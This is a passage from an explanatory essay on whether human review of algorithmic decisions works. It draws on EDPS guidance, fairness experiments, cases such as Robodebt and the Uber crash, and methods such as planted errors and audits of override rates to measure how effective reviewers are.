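Requiring proof only from agencies that want to adopt an algorithm creates a harder problem. Officials who work without one don't have to show that they decide well, and if they decide badly, people will suffer while the agency gathers its evidence. Public approval is also a weak safeguard by itself. Kentucky's legislature openly approved the bail recommendation, but its vote couldn't show how judges would respond.

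### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, agrees with Green about many of the problems but proposes a milder remedy. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. Two concern the technology, including the belief that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven concern how people and systems interact, including the beliefs that an output doesn't influence the reviewer's judgement and that the reviewer has the authority to reject it. The other three are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and want to.

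Several of these can fail together. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm at Poland's employment service sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia, staff were supposed to check the debt notices that the Robodebt system sent to welfare recipients, but performance targets favoured volume over accuracy. Training alone wouldn't have fixed either problem, because the reviewers' managers made careful review difficult.

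Like Green, the EDPS rejects the idea that a reviewer can make up for a defective algorithm. But it expects oversight to improve under better conditions, and most of its advice is about how to provide them. It also goes further, suggesting that an organisation should presume decisions are automated where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations. If Article 22 worked this way, an organisation would gain nothing by adding a nominal reviewer. However, the EDPS paper offers no legal interpretation, so this is only advice.

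### How little review it takes to look fair

The public may give an organisation no credit for allowing its reviewers more time. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. According to Hermstrüwer's seminar summary, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), the researchers assigned these versions at random and also varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief.

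Participants considered the algorithm less fair than the human. When a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, the gap disappeared among white and conservative participants but only narrowed among black liberals.

These group differences are less settled than the main result. After the team's first experiment, Langenbach (2025) reported in *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* that the gap persisted among black participants but was smaller than among white participants. Hermstrüwer later reported that black participants rated the courts that combined a judge with an algorithm as less fair than white participants did. The published abstract limits the exception to black liberals. In all three versions, a brief review was enough to close the gap overall.

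This insensitivity makes human-washing possible. Suppose a court can have a judge spend an hour or a minute reviewing each of an algorithm's recommendations. If the public considers both equally fair, the court gains as much legitimacy from the minute as from the hour. The judge who spends a minute may correct almost nothing, but defendants and voters will have less reason to object than if the algorithm had decided alone. Chen and colleagues warn that nominal oversight could legitimise seriously flawed systems in this way.

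The participants weren't necessarily naive. A defendant can name and criticise even a hurried judge, and people may reasonably value that. Some participants may also have skimmed past how long the review took, a common problem with vignettes. They weren't defendants, and someone facing prison might care much more whether the review took a minute or an hour. Still, a court can't use public acceptance as evidence that its review works.

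### Who takes the blame

A human reviewer can also protect an organisation after something has gone wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the reviewer absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the system or its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites her 2019 paper and adds that shifting blame in this way can keep a faulty system in use.

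In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver watched a television show on her phone. As the EDPS recounts, federal investigators criticised her for being distracted but also found that Uber's design hadn't done enough to ensure that she supervised the car. Arizona prosecutors charged the driver and not the company. She deserved some of the blame, but people get worse at watching for errors that rarely happen, and Uber had given her a job that many people would eventually do badly. A Kentucky judge could point to the legislature's recommendation, but the safety driver had nothing similar because her whole job was to step in.

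Chiodo and colleagues want the law to recognise how much a reviewer could have changed. They model an automated system as a program that can pause and ask a person a question. A question is "real" if the answer affects which results are still possible, leaving aside the option of stopping the program. They use this definition to distinguish three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Real questions | Example with a route planner |
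|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None, so the person can only let the program run or stop it | The planner proposes one route and the driver accepts or rejects it |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer becomes the result | The planner offers several routes and the driver picks one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, while the program is still working | The driver and the planner settle the departure time, stops and type of route together |

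The benefits supervisor's role is trivial monitoring, since she can only approve the investigation or stop it. Chiodo and colleagues say that people in this role are particularly prone to fatigue, automation bias and a lack of courage. They also list five sources of failure: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. An inquiry that examines only the reviewer misses the other four sources.

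They think involved interaction has the most potential for safety, though it makes responsibility harder to assign. Counting the real questions put to a reviewer is a good way to expose a nominal one, but it doesn't measure how independent her answers are. A doctor who discusses a case at length with a chatbot is in an involved interaction, but the chatbot may still be repeating her own diagnosis. The official arrangement can also be misleading. The rules allowed Polish advisers to change a jobseeker's category, but some managers forbade it.

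### Time, authority and training

A reviewer needs the authority to refuse, because without it she can't correct anything. But formal authority is not enough if she loses something by using it. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi ran an experiment in which participants predicted reoffending. Paying them for accuracy didn't make them more responsive to a machine's advice, but paying them to follow it did. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre of 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions. The professionals were no more inclined to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

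The evidence for giving reviewers more time is weaker than one would expect. Working against a countdown didn't make automation bias more frequent among the pathologists who estimated tumour cells. Until there are better studies, the case for more time is mostly common sense, since reviewers can't check evidence they haven't had time to open.

Some experimental evidence supports training that includes actual failures. Skitka's students made fewer commission errors after it, but no fewer omission errors. Explanations are a riskier remedy. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

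The EDPS also recommends having a second person check critical decisions. A second person didn't help Skitka's two-person crews, who shared one automated aid. It is more promising to have two reviewers decide without knowing each other's answers, and at least one of them should work without the system's output.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Airports can test more directly whether review works. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times, and the screener then learns whether she caught them. Because the airport knows which threats were inserted, it can calculate her catch rate, which is c in the arithmetic of review.

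A benefits agency could test its reviewers by planting files whose payment history plainly contradicts the score, as long as it removed them before anybody investigated a claimant. It would need many such files to estimate a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If she catches 60 of 100, it runs from about 50% to 69%. The agency would also have to include some outputs it had verified as correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error.

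The EDPS credits the technique with keeping screeners alert. There is a stronger case for using it to measure how often reviewers catch errors, provided that the planted errors resemble the system's real ones. If the planted errors are easier to spot, or never fit the reviewer's prejudices, the test will overstate the share of real errors she catches.

### What an override rate can't show

Records of how often reviewers override a system are easy to collect but also easy to misread. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor writes that this rate raises questions about the officers' autonomy but may also reflect trust in the tool.

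Suppose three offices each receive 1,000 outputs and override 50 of them. The numbers are invented.

| Office | Wrong outputs before review | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

Offices A, B and C all have an override rate of 5%. The reviewers in office A are perfect, those in office B miss three quarters of the errors, and those in office C would get better results by signing everything. A high override rate can be just as misleading, as with the Zhejiang loan officers, whose employer wanted more approvals.

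To tell the offices apart, an auditor has to find out which outputs were wrong. She could draw a random sample of files, including ones where the reviewer agreed with the system, and have someone decide them from the original evidence without seeing the score or the reviewer's decision. If the reviewers had recorded their own judgement before seeing the output, as a pathologist can, she could also see how often the output changed their minds. The EDPS points out that sampling after the fact comes too late for people the system has already harmed, and that errors in unsampled cases can go unnoticed. It suggests checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

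The records an agency requires from its reviewers can also change what they do. The EDPS suggests that reviewers might have to explain why they rejected an output. If only rejections need an explanation, as in Kentucky, agreeing will be quicker. The agency could also ask for reasons in a random share of agreements. A reviewer who had never opened the file would find it hard to give any.
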